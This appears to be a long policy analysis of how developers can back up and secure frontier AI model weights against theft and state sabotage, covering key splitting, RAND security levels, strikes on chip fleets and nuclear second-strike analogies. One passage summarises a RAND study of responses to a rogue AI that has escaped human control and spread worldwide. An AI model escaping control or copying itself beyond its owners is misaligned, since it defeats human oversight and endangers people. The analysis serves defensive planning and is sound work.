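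A key is also easier to smuggle out than the weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or pass them on in conversation. A 256-bit key fits on a slip of paper. The size of the encrypted files still helps the owner, unless a thief has already taken them and is waiting for the key.

### Splitting the key among five people

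An owner can split a key into five shares so that any three are enough to rebuild it and any two reveal nothing. The standard method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key in a curve. The owner chooses a formula of the form

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*²

where *a* is the key and *b* and *c* are random numbers. Each of five people receives one point on the curve. Three points fix a curve of this kind completely, so any three people can work out *a*. Two points fit a curve for every possible value of *a*, so two people are no closer to the key than a stranger.

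For example, if the key is 7, the owner might choose *y* = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*². The five shares, for *x* from 1 to 5, are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The holders of the first three can recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Real systems do the same with very large numbers and arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock.

A thief now has to steal three shares. A saboteur also has to eliminate three, because the remaining two are useless. If each share is as likely to be stolen or eliminated as a whole key was, the possible arrangements compare as follows.

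| How the owner keeps the key | Key survives | Thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One whole key | 50% | 2% |
| Five whole copies | 96.9% | 9.6% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 50% | 0.008% |
| Five shares, any two needed | 81.3% | 0.4% |
| Ten shares, any three needed | 94.5% | 0.09% |

The three-of-five split almost eliminates theft, but against this saboteur the split key is no more likely to survive than a single whole key. If a stronger saboteur destroys each share 90% of the time, the split key survives less than 1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single key. Against a weaker saboteur who destroys each share 10% of the time, the split key survives 99% of the time, compared with 90% for a single key. An owner worried about both theft and sabotage should therefore create more than the usual five shares and keep the number needed to recover the key low. With ten shares, any three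 of which are enough, the key survives almost as often as it would with five whole copies, and the theft risk is about a hundredth as high.

A share may be harder to destroy than these figures suggest, since it can be kept in any safe or bank vault. But a saboteur might target the people who hold the shares, or wait until several of them are in the same building. At SL5, RAND recommends bodyguards and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material, and an owner who splits a key would need to protect everyone who holds a share in the same way.

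### A model in use

A chip has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so encryption protects a stored backup much better than a working copy. At SL4, RAND recommends confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the chip decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only its answers. The key is created inside that sealed hardware and never leaves it. If a missile destroys the chip, it also destroys the key, and any copy encrypted with that key can't be decrypted, so the owner needs a separate backup under a different key.

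Current chips fall short of this design. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial products don't claim to withstand physical attack. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 RAND report, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract the weights. He contrasted weights with cryptographic keys, which engineers have spent decades learning to use without exposing.

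The copies that serve customers are therefore a more serious theft risk than well-kept backups. If a developer serves a model from ten sites, each with a 2% chance of theft, the overall risk is 18%. An encrypted backup with a three-of-five key would add less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A developer that refuses to make such a backup for fear of theft barely reduces that risk and leaves its model much easier to destroy. Backups would make up more of the total risk for an unreleased model, but strong encryption would still keep the risk they add small.

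### Backups behind a bandwidth limit

The strictest security measures also make backups harder. At SL4, RAND suggests using hardware to limit the data leaving a protected system each year to about 5% of the size of the weights. Copying the whole model through that connection would take about 20 years, whether for theft or for backup. At SL5, RAND suggests letting no more than 50 GB a month leave an isolated network, so transferring two terabytes would take more than three years. It makes an exception for specialised hardware that can hold the weights but never release them, though in 2024 it knew of no such hardware.

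Thiergart and colleagues propose a more practical arrangement in their first draft of a security standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft places every system that directly handles the weights in a "weight enclave" within a single building. If a transfer between enclaves is too large for the permitted connection, staff must carry it on encrypted physical media.

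This rule hardly affects the final backup, because a courier can easily carry a finished model on a disk, but it matters more during training. If a courier takes a checkpoint to another site once a day and the journey takes a day, the newest off-site copy can be almost two days old when an attack destroys the first site. Losing two days would set back a 100-day run by 2%, compared with less than 0.3% if the checkpoints were sent over a slow network link. That loss is tolerable, and probably worth accepting to keep thieves out of the network.

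The task force treats it as an open question whether long-distance links will be secure enough for large transfers. If so, the couriers may be unnecessary, but otherwise developers may find it very difficult to spread a training run over several sites, which would keep more of their chips within range of a single attack. Thiergart and colleagues' goals include availability, secrecy and protection from tampering, and they recognise that a rival state might want to prevent a developer from having a model as well as to acquire it.

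### Where developers stand

Most frontier developers appear to be a long way from SL5. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). A few might have been adopting some SL4 measures, and some were much further behind. She said that the estimate was her own and that developers don't publish this information. She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which even SL2 forbids. Developers may have improved since then, but even one at SL3 could expect to keep out only criminals and disloyal employees, not a determined intelligence agency.

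The task force's threat model is much more demanding. It assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, supported by a state's existing infrastructure. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and the 2026 draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. These preparations are meant to let a developer switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though the task force says this doesn't mean they endorse all of it.

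Governments have also begun to work on standards. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI data-centre security. The agenda included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the task force's SL5 draft (NIST, 2026). According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, NIST has since released a first public draft of its own analysis and recommendations. None of this shows how well any particular developer guards its backups.

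### Know-how leaks through people

A thief may not need the weights if they can steal the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to this knowledge. It lists 44 attack vectors and defines five security levels, alongside the five for weights.

A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its knowledge is spread across documents, code, conversations and people's memories. An employee can give away a valuable technique in a conference talk without meaning to. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even unsophisticated attackers could often exploit people and sloppy procedures. Limiting the number of weight backups doesn't protect this knowledge.

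Stolen techniques can't replace trained weights, because the thief still has to train a model, but they can greatly reduce the compute required. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who obtained a year's worth of improvements could train an equally good model with about a third of the compute.

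Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge they need. Like limiting copies of the weights, this makes theft harder but sabotage easier. If only three people understand a complete training method, a spy has few people to recruit, but a saboteur could do lasting damage by killing or abducting them.

### When a rival steals a copy

A stolen copy can reduce a rival's reason to destroy the original, because it closes the gap between the two states just as destruction would. For this reason, a defender of MAIM has suggested that theft is a kind of maiming. Theft also has practical advantages for the rival, because it doesn't require an open attack and the owner can't reverse it with a backup.

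But theft can also make destruction more attractive. A rival that has stolen the model could destroy every other copy and become its only owner, whereas before the theft an attack could at best have left the two sides even. Surviving backups remove this incentive because the original owner would still have the model. An owner that suspects a theft therefore has more reason to keep good backups, even though the thief may have stolen the model from one.

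Thiergart's account of the race also gives reason to doubt that theft would calm a rival. She expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply when two states are nearly level and AI is starting to automate its own development, because a delay of weeks or perhaps days could then decide the outcome. She adds that stolen technical secrets can help an attacker plan better sabotage. If she is right, catching up through theft would do little to calm a state that thinks it can win, and could make an attack more likely.

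A shortage of chips would also limit what a thief can do with the model. Suppose the thief has a tenth of the owner's computing power for running it. Both states could run equally capable AI researchers, but the owner could run ten times as many. If research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers, work that takes the owner six months would take the thief five years. The owner would soon have a better model, and the thief would have to steal that one too.

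A rival that has copied the weights has little reason left to destroy the owner's copies, but as much reason as before to slow down the owner's data centres.

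## A model of strikes on computing hardware: what surviving weights can still do

A model's weights must be loaded onto chips before anyone can use them, so an attacker that can't destroy every copy may still be able to stop the owner from using the model by destroying the chips. This is a serious objection to the claim that sabotage comes too late once training ends.

The objection is strongest when the owner needs many instances of the model at once. An instance writes its answer one token at a time, so an owner with 10,000 urgent tasks and a single instance must queue nearly all of them. Military work often can't wait, since a code-breaking or cyber-defence system that answers a month late may be useless. Research can wait longer, but most new ideas fail, so a laboratory advances by trying many at once. MAIM's red line accordingly refers to thousands of automated researchers, not one.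 AI research also needs chips for experiments, because the usual way to test an idea is to train a small model with it.

*AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that data centres that train and serve military AI will become plausible targets, as airfields and missile silos were in the Cold War. It also warns of cyberattacks, interference with supply chains, and propaganda that stirs up local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects they need. Such opposition could slow the replacement of destroyed hardware.

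### What one server can do

Suppose a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips survives an attack. The chips have 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight takes up 1,000 GB, so it fits with 128 GB to spare. The weights of the top open models also take up around 1 TB, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from MIRI.

All the instances on the server can share one set of weights, but each needs its own memory for the text it is working on. If each instance needs 8 GB, the server can run 16 of them. The 8 GB is an assumption, and the true figure depends heavily on the length of the text and the model's design.

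To generate the next token for all 16 instances, the chips have to read the weights from memory. Together they can read 38.4 TB per second, so reading all 1,128 GB takes about 29 milliseconds, and each instance generates about 34 tokens per second. A model like Ling-1T could go faster because it uses only some of its weights for each token, but real servers seldom reach the full speed of their memory.

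One surviving server preserves the model but can run only sixteen instances of it. They could advise a government or help a small team of engineers, but they couldn't replace a research laboratory with thousands of staff.

Extra servers let the owner run more instances of the model, and many more if a fast network links them. Nine separate servers each need their own copy of the weights. If they work as one machine, they can share a single copy, which frees memory for more instances.

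| Surviving hardware | Chips | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 16 |
| Nine separate servers | 72 | 144 |
| Nine linked servers | 72 | 1,144 |
| 625 separate servers | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 81 servers, linked in groups of nine | 648 | 10,296 |

An attacker could therefore do a lot of damage by breaking up a fleet's network, even if most of its chips survived. But the table suggests that denying all large-scale use would be hard. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. An owner that had 100,000 H200s and lost 95% of them could still run 10,000 instances on the remaining 5,000. If the owner could link the surviving chips, the attacker would have to destroy more than 99% of the fleet to push it below 10,000 instances. Instances that each needed 32 GB would require about four times as many chips, which is still a fraction of the original cluster.

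The surviving instances could search for weaknesses in an opponent's software or analyse intelligence with little computing beyond what they run on. Instances working as automated researchers could write code and study old results, but they would soon run short of chips for experiments. So it is probably easier to keep a rival from developing its next model than to stop it from using its current one.

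### Finding the last few thousand chips

Barnett examines whether governments could restrain AI by agreement, which small clusters would also make harder. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor every cluster able to run it, which he considers much harder than preventing its training and perhaps prohibitively difficult.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 16 of them could hold the trillion-parameter model and run 35 instances. The threshold was meant to accompany limits on training. A state that already had the weights could run a useful number of instances without exceeding it.

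The proposal also acknowledges that it would be hard to show that a country has no secret project running on undeclared chips. An attacker would have the same difficulty finding them. Chips are harder to hide than disks because they need electricity and cooling and must be bought from one of very few manufacturers. But 5,000 H200s draw only about 3.5 megawatts at their rated power, less than a thousandth of what the UAE plans for its AI campus. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. This would help an attacker destroy most of a rival's compute, but not the last few thousand chips.

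### What it would take to remove every running copy

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) gives some idea of what complete denial of use would involve, though it considers a different emergency, in which an AI has escaped human control, spread around the world and become an imminent threat to humanity. Vermeer examines three options for what the United States could do by itself, at short notice and with global reach.

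One way to attack computing hardware is with an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated high in the atmosphere. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, so nobody can know how many chips it would destroy without trying it. In an extreme example, Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

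The pulse would be more reliable against power grids than against chips, which fits Delaney's judgement that a few such detonations could set American AI back by years. Knocking out the grid would stop a rival from using its AI without destroying the weights or the processors, but it would also cut off electricity to hospitals, water systems and everyone else on the grid.

Vermeer's second option is to shut down the global Internet. He doubts that this is possible, because the network has many alternative routes and many operators in different countries. A shutdown would badly disrupt finance, public safety and industry, and at best it would contain the AI. Someone would still have to remove the copies on individual machines and organise that work without the Internet.

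The remaining option is to release other software against the rogue AI. Some programs would compete with it for computing resources, and others would find and erase it. Vermeer thinks this might be more effective than the first two options, but it is highly speculative, and the programs designed to erase the AI might themselves escape control. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that countries would need to plan together before a crisis, which makes prevention more important.

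The comparison with a rival state is imperfect, because a rogue AI might keep copying itself and adapt to each countermeasure, whereas a state's backups stay where its staff put them. Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would be preferable if the targets were known. A state attacking a rival would usually know at least some of the targets.

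In other ways, a rival state would be harder to deal with than a rogue AI. It has armed forces, and a nuclear power could answer an attack with a nuclear strike. It can also keep its weights offline, where neither an Internet shutdown nor a program sent to hunt for them could reach them. An electromagnetic pulse does most of its damage through long cables, so an unplugged disk inside a concrete building would be fairly safe. Vermeer warns that even a rogue AI might recover from backed-up systems after a pulse. A government with disks and trained staff should recover more easily.

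### What destroying most of the chips would achieve

A state that ruled out such extreme measures could still destroy many of its rival's chips and hope for a useful delay. A published simulation of strikes on American and Chinese AI hardware estimates how long that delay would last.

The simulation removes some of a country's chips to represent an attack, then measures how much later the country reaches a target such as superintelligence. It expresses the target in effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the quality of the software. If a better method halves the computing needed for a given result, the same chips count double. The simulation projects each country's supply of chips from a forecast of global growth and Epoch AI's data on large clusters. China's share of world compute starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that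 Chinese companies will find it harder to import, smuggle or rent chips. A second model estimates how quickly software improves with a given amount of compute.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, first version | The largest data centres | Very little delay, even with 90% of current compute gone |
| Minimal, second version | Chip factories | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
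| Medium | Data centres and chip factories together | A similar peak, but attacks stay effective until later |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90% of new compute every month | By far the longest delay |

Destroying data centres achieves little in the simulation because countries are adding chips so fast. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and expects that to double every year, to 200 in a year and 400 in two years. If an attack destroys 90 units today and the country keeps to its building plans, it will have 110 in a year, which is more than it had before the attack, and 310 in two years.

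Destroying chip factories prevents that recovery, but it works best while most of the chips a rival will need don't yet exist. By the time a government has good evidence that powerful AI is close, its rival may already have installed enough chips. The medium attack has a more lasting effect because the rival loses its existing chips and can't replace them while the factories are out of operation.

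The author describes the likely delay as one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of no more than three years in any scenario. Even that would require destroying several dozen sites on the territory of a nuclear power, as well as parts of the chip supply chain. This would be especially difficult for China, which would have more targets to hit than the United States would and less ability to reach them. China also depends on chips from the supply chain it would be attacking.

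### Giving the surviving chips to one project

The losses in the simulation shrink further if the government takes over the surviving chips and gives most to its leading developer. The author assumed the developer would get 90% of them and stop serving customers so it could use all its chips for research.

Suppose the leading developer has a fifth of the country's compute. In the simulation, developers normally spend 37% of their compute on customers, which leaves this one with 12.6% of the national total for research. An attack then destroys 90% of the country's chips, and the developer receives nine-tenths of the rest, or 9% of the original total. If it uses all of that for research, its research compute has fallen by only 29%.

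In the simulation, this reallocation nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack. After the weaker attacks on chip factories, it can even leave the leading developer with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. A limited strike meant to slow a rival might instead provoke a national programme.

The offset may be smaller in practice. Chips from many companies sit in different buildings, and some would lack the fast connections that training needs. A country can also reassign its chips only once. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American foreign-policy research institute CSIS, predicts that China will centralise its compute anyway, in clusters of 100,000 GPUs or more, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones. If China does this before an attack, it will have fewer idle chips to reassign afterwards, and its largest clusters will be more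 tempting targets.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation measures only how long an attack delays the training of a future model. If an attack stopped a country from running its current models for the army, the hospitals and the tax office, that would count only where it slowed research. When the government takes chips away from commercial customers, the simulation counts this as a gain for the leading project and doesn't subtract the harm to the economy. It therefore understates what the victim loses, although its estimate of how little the attacker gains in the race may be right.

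It also seems to assume that backups survive. After the attack, the leading developer uses some of its chips to run AI research assistants, which it could do only if their weights had survived. Erasing every copy as well would presumably cause a longer delay, because the developer would have to use scarce chips to retrain its assistants. Offsite copies are therefore one reason the simulated delays are so short.

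The results depend heavily on how fast software improves. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A developer that has lost 90% of its chips and cannot replace them needs a tenfold improvement in software efficiency before it can train the model it could have trained just before the attack. This takes about two years and one month at the slow rate, and less than seven months at the fast rate. Both figures are probably too low, because losing the chips would also slow software research. With such a wide range, any single estimate of the delay is very uncertain.

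The author also assumed the victim would keep to its original building plans. Private investors and insurers might not want to pay for data centres that an enemy has just shown it can bomb, and the government might not make up the difference. If construction slowed, the delay would be longer. Delaney advised the author, so the simulation isn't entirely independent of the earlier debate.

Even so, its main result doesn't depend on precise estimates. The simulated attacks would be acts of war on a very large scale, and they would delay the victim by years rather than stop it permanently. The victim would probably use that time to move its projects into hardened or hidden sites, which would make a second attack harder.

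### Waiting for replacement chips

The time it takes to replace the chips can matter more than the share destroyed. Another simulation estimated that a developer with a tenth of the usual research compute would advance about six times more slowly (80% range 3.5 to 8 times) while AI was speeding up its own development.

Suppose a developer has six years of such work ahead of it and loses nine-tenths of its chips. If it replaces them all after one year, it will have done two months' work in that year and be ten months behind. If replacement takes three years, it will be two and a half years behind. If it never replaces them, the work will take 36 years. Better software would shorten these delays, but the attacker's success would still depend mostly on keeping new chips away from its rival.

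The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a cruder estimate, equating a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. This suggests that a country that lost 90% of its chips wouldn't be set back by a decade, although the estimate describes two countries that are both still building, not one recovering from an attack.

A country that lost data centres could replace its hardware most easily if chip factories kept running. China would have the most difficulty if it could no longer buy or smuggle foreign chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China may be able to make significant numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s if American sanctions remain leaky, and later if the United States enforces them well. An attack on China's data centres combined with an effective chip blockade could therefore cause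 a much longer delay than the same attack on the United States. American developers depend on factories in Taiwan, so they would also have great difficulty replacing hardware if those factories were destroyed.

An owner that only wants to run a model it already has could recover much sooner, because it needs a few thousand chips rather than 100,000. It could take them from commercial data centres. It could also move its work abroad, as many AWS customers did after the Gulf strikes, if it had a copy of its weights and access to chips there.

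If backup copies of the weights survive, an attack that might have deprived the owner of its model only delays the owner's use of it. The delay could be days if spare chips are available nearby, or years if the attacker also controls the chip supply.

An owner could also keep spare chips in storage. On the assumptions above, between 648 and 5,000 H200s would be enough to restart a fleet of 10,000 instances. They would cost far more than a backup of the weights and would gradually become obsolete, but they would still cost little compared with a frontier training cluster. Barnett worries that governments might stockpile chips before an international ban, to keep some AI capability that nobody can monitor. A rival could not easily distinguish such a stockpile from a reserve meant only for recovery after an attack.

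## Missile submarines: how far the second-strike comparison holds

A state that hides its weights and keeps chips in reserve is preparing to recover from an attack. Nuclear powers faced a similar problem during the Cold War and built second-strike forces, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Officials and experts regularly compare advanced AI with nuclear weapons, as the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes. The comparison is appealing here because a hidden disk, like a missile submarine, survives when the attacker doesn't know where to aim.

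### Having weapons and being able to strike back

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, argued that deterring an attack "means being able to strike back in spite of it". He disagreed with the many Western politicians and writers of the late 1950s who thought the United States and the Soviet Union had deterred each other simply by owning nuclear weapons. A comment on his article in Air & Space Forces Magazine explained that deterrence depends less on the weapons a country has than "on what we would have left".

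The journalist Richard Rovere had written that only a madman would attack a country that had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, even if the attacker had ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that a bomber's chance of surviving such an attack would be about one in a million, even if the ten bombers were kept in very strong shelters at separate bases. Another columnist, Joseph Alsop, had counted at least 400 American bomber bases in NATO countries, too many for a surprise attack to destroy. Wohlstetter put the number at less than a tenth of that.

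Building more bases was a poor solution. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile costing $16 million might destroy it. Wohlstetter thought the defender would lose at least ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spent, even allowing for missiles that failed or missed. A later Pentagon study, led by Kent, found that defences meant to limit the damage from a nuclear attack had the same weakness, because the Soviet Union could overwhelm them with a larger attack for less money. Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, credits the study with shifting American policy towards a secure second strike.

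Making another copy of a model's weights costs much less than attacking one, which favours the defender. Data centres are more vulnerable to attack, which makes them more like bomber bases than missile submarines.

### Polaris and the six hurdles

The US Navy's Polaris submarines, which could launch nuclear missiles from underwater, began patrols in 1960. An attacker can target a bomber base years in advance, but a submarine on patrol keeps moving and stays hidden. To disarm a country with several submarines at sea, the attacker has to find all of them at about the same time, because any it misses can fire back.

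Wohlstetter had already recognised that mobility and concealment would help Polaris submarines survive, and that the Navy could keep more of them at sea if it stationed supply ships overseas. A submarine in port is an easy target, and so is a copy of a model's weights in a well-known commercial data centre.

But he warned against treating Polaris as a complete solution. A retaliatory force had to clear six hurdles, and failing at any one would make it useless. Most of these hurdles have a rough equivalent for an owner that wants to use a model after an attack.

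| Hurdle | Difficulty for nuclear forces | Equivalent for backed-up weights |
|---|---|---|
| Operate safely and affordably in peacetime | High costs, accidents and false alarms | Theft |
| Survive the attack | Bases at known addresses | Copies at known addresses, or with a shared weakness |
| Decide to retaliate and send the order | Jammed signals and ruined command centres | Missing keys, or no one with authority to use them |
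| Reach enemy territory | Fuel, tankers and foreign bases | Chips, electricity, software and staff |
| Get past active defences | Fighters and anti-aircraft missiles | Repeat attacks on the new data centre |
| Destroy the target despite shelters | Too few warheads, or warheads too small | Too few instances to achieve the owner's aim in time |

Offline copies of the weights meet the requirement of surviving an attack at least as well as Polaris did. They may do better, because the owner of one surviving copy can make as many more as it likes, while a nuclear force may need many of its weapons to survive. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 if they had no shelters, but that it would take about 60 if they had strong shelters and over a thousand if the shelters were deep in rock.

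Sending the order to fire was the weak point of all mobile weapons, including Polaris, because an enemy might jam long-distance signals or destroy the centres that sent them. A government could reduce this problem by letting crews fire without orders, but Wohlstetter warned that decentralising control too far would lead to accidents. An owner of weights faces a milder version of the same choice. If the person who keeps the disk also has the whole decryption key, the model can return to service even if everyone at headquarters is dead, but a thief needs to rob or bribe only one person. Unlike missiles, though, weights don't need to be used within minutes or even weeks, so a disk can wait until the owner has re-established control.

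The comparison is much weaker for what happens after surviving an attack. A missile submarine carries its own missiles, warheads and crew, and needs only an order to fire. A backup disk holds only the weights, so its owner has to find chips and power before the model can run. During that time the attacker can watch for new data centres and strike again.

The closest AI equivalent of a Polaris submarine would be a hidden cluster with the weights already loaded, its own power supply, and staff who knew what to do if they lost contact with headquarters. Even a small cluster could perhaps launch cyberattacks soon after a strike. But it would be easier to find than a disk holding a backup copy, and a rival might see it as a weapon.

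### Why a small chance of retaliation is enough

A second-strike force deters an attack on a country by threatening retaliation, while a backup discourages sabotage of an AI project by making it less likely to stop the project.

To deter an attack, a hidden backup of model weights must be more likely to survive than a hidden missile submarine. According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a 2023 symposium paper, optimists about nuclear deterrence often argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. An attacker has to take seriously even a small chance of losing several cities. It has much less reason to worry about a small chance that its rival will keep a copy of the weights.

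Suppose that an attacker gains *G* if nothing survives and suffers harm *H* if something does. The attack itself costs *C*, and *p* is the chance that something survives. On average, the attack is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pH* − *C*, so the attacker does better to hold back if

*p* > (*G* − *C*) / (*G* + *H*)

If *C* is a tenth of *G* and the surviving weapons would do harm *H* worth 99 times *G*, any survival chance above 0.9% deters the attack. With the same *C*, a backup that does the attacker no harm, so that *H* is zero, needs a survival chance above 90%. A backup with an 80% chance of surviving would therefore not deter this attacker, even though an arsenal with a 2% chance would.

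The attacker may also value the delay it causes by destroying chips. If that delay alone is worth 0.5*G*, it outweighs the 0.1*G* the attacker loses by attacking. The attacker would then benefit even if it were certain that a copy would survive, so no number of backups would deter it.

Backups have one advantage over missile submarines: they are just as useful when the saboteur is anonymous, whereas a submarine is of little use if the victim doesn't know whom to retaliate against. Karl Mueller discusses how to avert attacks against AI projects in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He counts hardening, concealment and resilience as forms of denial, and points out that a government can't easily threaten to punish cyberattacks, sabotage or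 assassinations if it can't prove who carried them out.

Each extra copy of a model's weights also gives a thief another chance to steal the whole model. Adding submarines doesn't create a comparable risk, because a thief who steals a warhead gets only that one, and the country keeps the rest of its arsenal.

### Whether hidden forces stay hidden

Counterforce attacks aim to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is making such attacks more likely to succeed. Countries have protected their arsenals by hardening them, hiding them and building many weapons, and the paper argues that all three methods are becoming less effective.

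Their clearest example is accuracy. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of their work, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. If an attacker fires two such warheads at each of a country's 200 silos, and every shot is independent, there is still an 87% chance that at least one silo survives. Firing a third warhead at each silo cuts that chance to 18%.

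Accurate weapons don't help an attacker who doesn't know where a disk is. Lieber and Press also think better sensors and faster data processing are making mobile weapons easier to find, but that threatens submarines more than disks, because a submarine makes noise and its metal hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, while an unplugged disk gives off no signal. An attacker would more likely find a disk through an informer, an intercepted message or a record of who visited a vault. AI could speed up the search through such records, so advances that make models more worth hiding might also make their copies easier to find.

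Lieber and Press warn that cutting nuclear arsenals leaves an attacker with fewer targets to destroy. Following advice to keep few copies of model weights has the same side effect.

Experts disagree about how vulnerable submarines have become. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, reply that Lieber and Press give no technically valid reason to doubt the survival of American missile submarines. Cote (2019) argues that vulnerability depends on whose submarines they are, who is hunting them and where, because undersea geography favours some countries over others. Stefanick (2025) concludes that improvements in underwater sensing, communication and autonomous vehicles are more likely to protect missile submarines than to threaten them over the long term, since a country can use the same technology to detect whoever is following its submarines.

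But concealment has failed before. The Belfer Center brief says that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. CSBA, an American defence research institute, explains how in *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* The US Navy developed passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise without revealing the listener, and placed a network of underwater sensors off the American coast and at narrow passages to the open ocean. From the early 1960s to the late 1970s, it followed Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their deployments and prepared to attack them if necessary. That advantage began to erode in the mid-1970s, after the Soviet Union learned from John Walker's spy ring how easily the Americans could hear its submarines.

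The Soviet navy had therefore relied on a hiding place that was much less secure than it thought. An owner of backed-up weights could make the same mistake, because an intelligence service that found a secret disk would have good reason to keep quiet until it was ready to attack. The owner might believe it had three hidden copies when it had none. The owner could move the disks from time to time so that the enemy's information went out of date, but a spy might follow the courier.

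Model weights also cost much less to hide than missile submarines. Lieber and Press expect powerful countries to keep survivable nuclear forces and weaker ones to struggle. The Columbia class, America's next missile submarine, should cost about $128 billion, according to Cote, while almost any state could afford to hide a disk of model weights. But Wohlstetter thought totalitarian countries could keep military secrets much better than Western democracies, and authoritarian governments may have the same advantage in hiding weights.

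### When the model threatens the submarines

A submarine that can retaliate doesn't necessarily threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. The submarine-launched warheads of 1985 could destroy cities, but each had only a 9% chance of destroying a given silo, so they couldn't eliminate an enemy's land-based missiles. Each side could keep such weapons hidden at sea while the other remained fairly confident that it could retaliate. Modern warheads are accurate enough to weaken that confidence.

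Backed-up weights offer even less stability than missile submarines. The model that an owner preserves for protection may also be good at cyberattacks or at finding submarines. A rival that fears for its nuclear forces then has more reason to attack the project, and learning that the weights are safely hidden could make it more afraid. In the collection from Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believes its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

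James Fearon, in another chapter, thinks such fears exaggerate what AI can do. He argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable against a nuclear power with well-prepared forces. The attack would be extremely complex, and nobody could test it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade such a country.

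If Fearon is right, a nuclear power has much less to fear from a rival's backed-up model, because its secure missile submarines would let it defend its survival whatever the model did. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so even a mistaken fear of losing the submarines could lead to war.

### Riding out the race to AGI

Frelinger and Mueller apply Cold War lessons more broadly in their AGI Rideout strategy, which calls for a more resilient AI ecosystem and ways to counter AI-enabled weapons. They see a serious danger in the very belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes and to give American leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

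The paper's abstract does not mention model weights or backups. Neither does *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of the paper, though it lists more measures than the abstract. According to the review, the paper calls for hardening, redundancy, dispersal, protection of key people, a new agency to respond to threats from AI and an intelligence centre to detect them. The paper also reportedly rejects preventive attacks of the kind MAIM contemplates. Keeping offline copies of weights would fit easily into such a programme.

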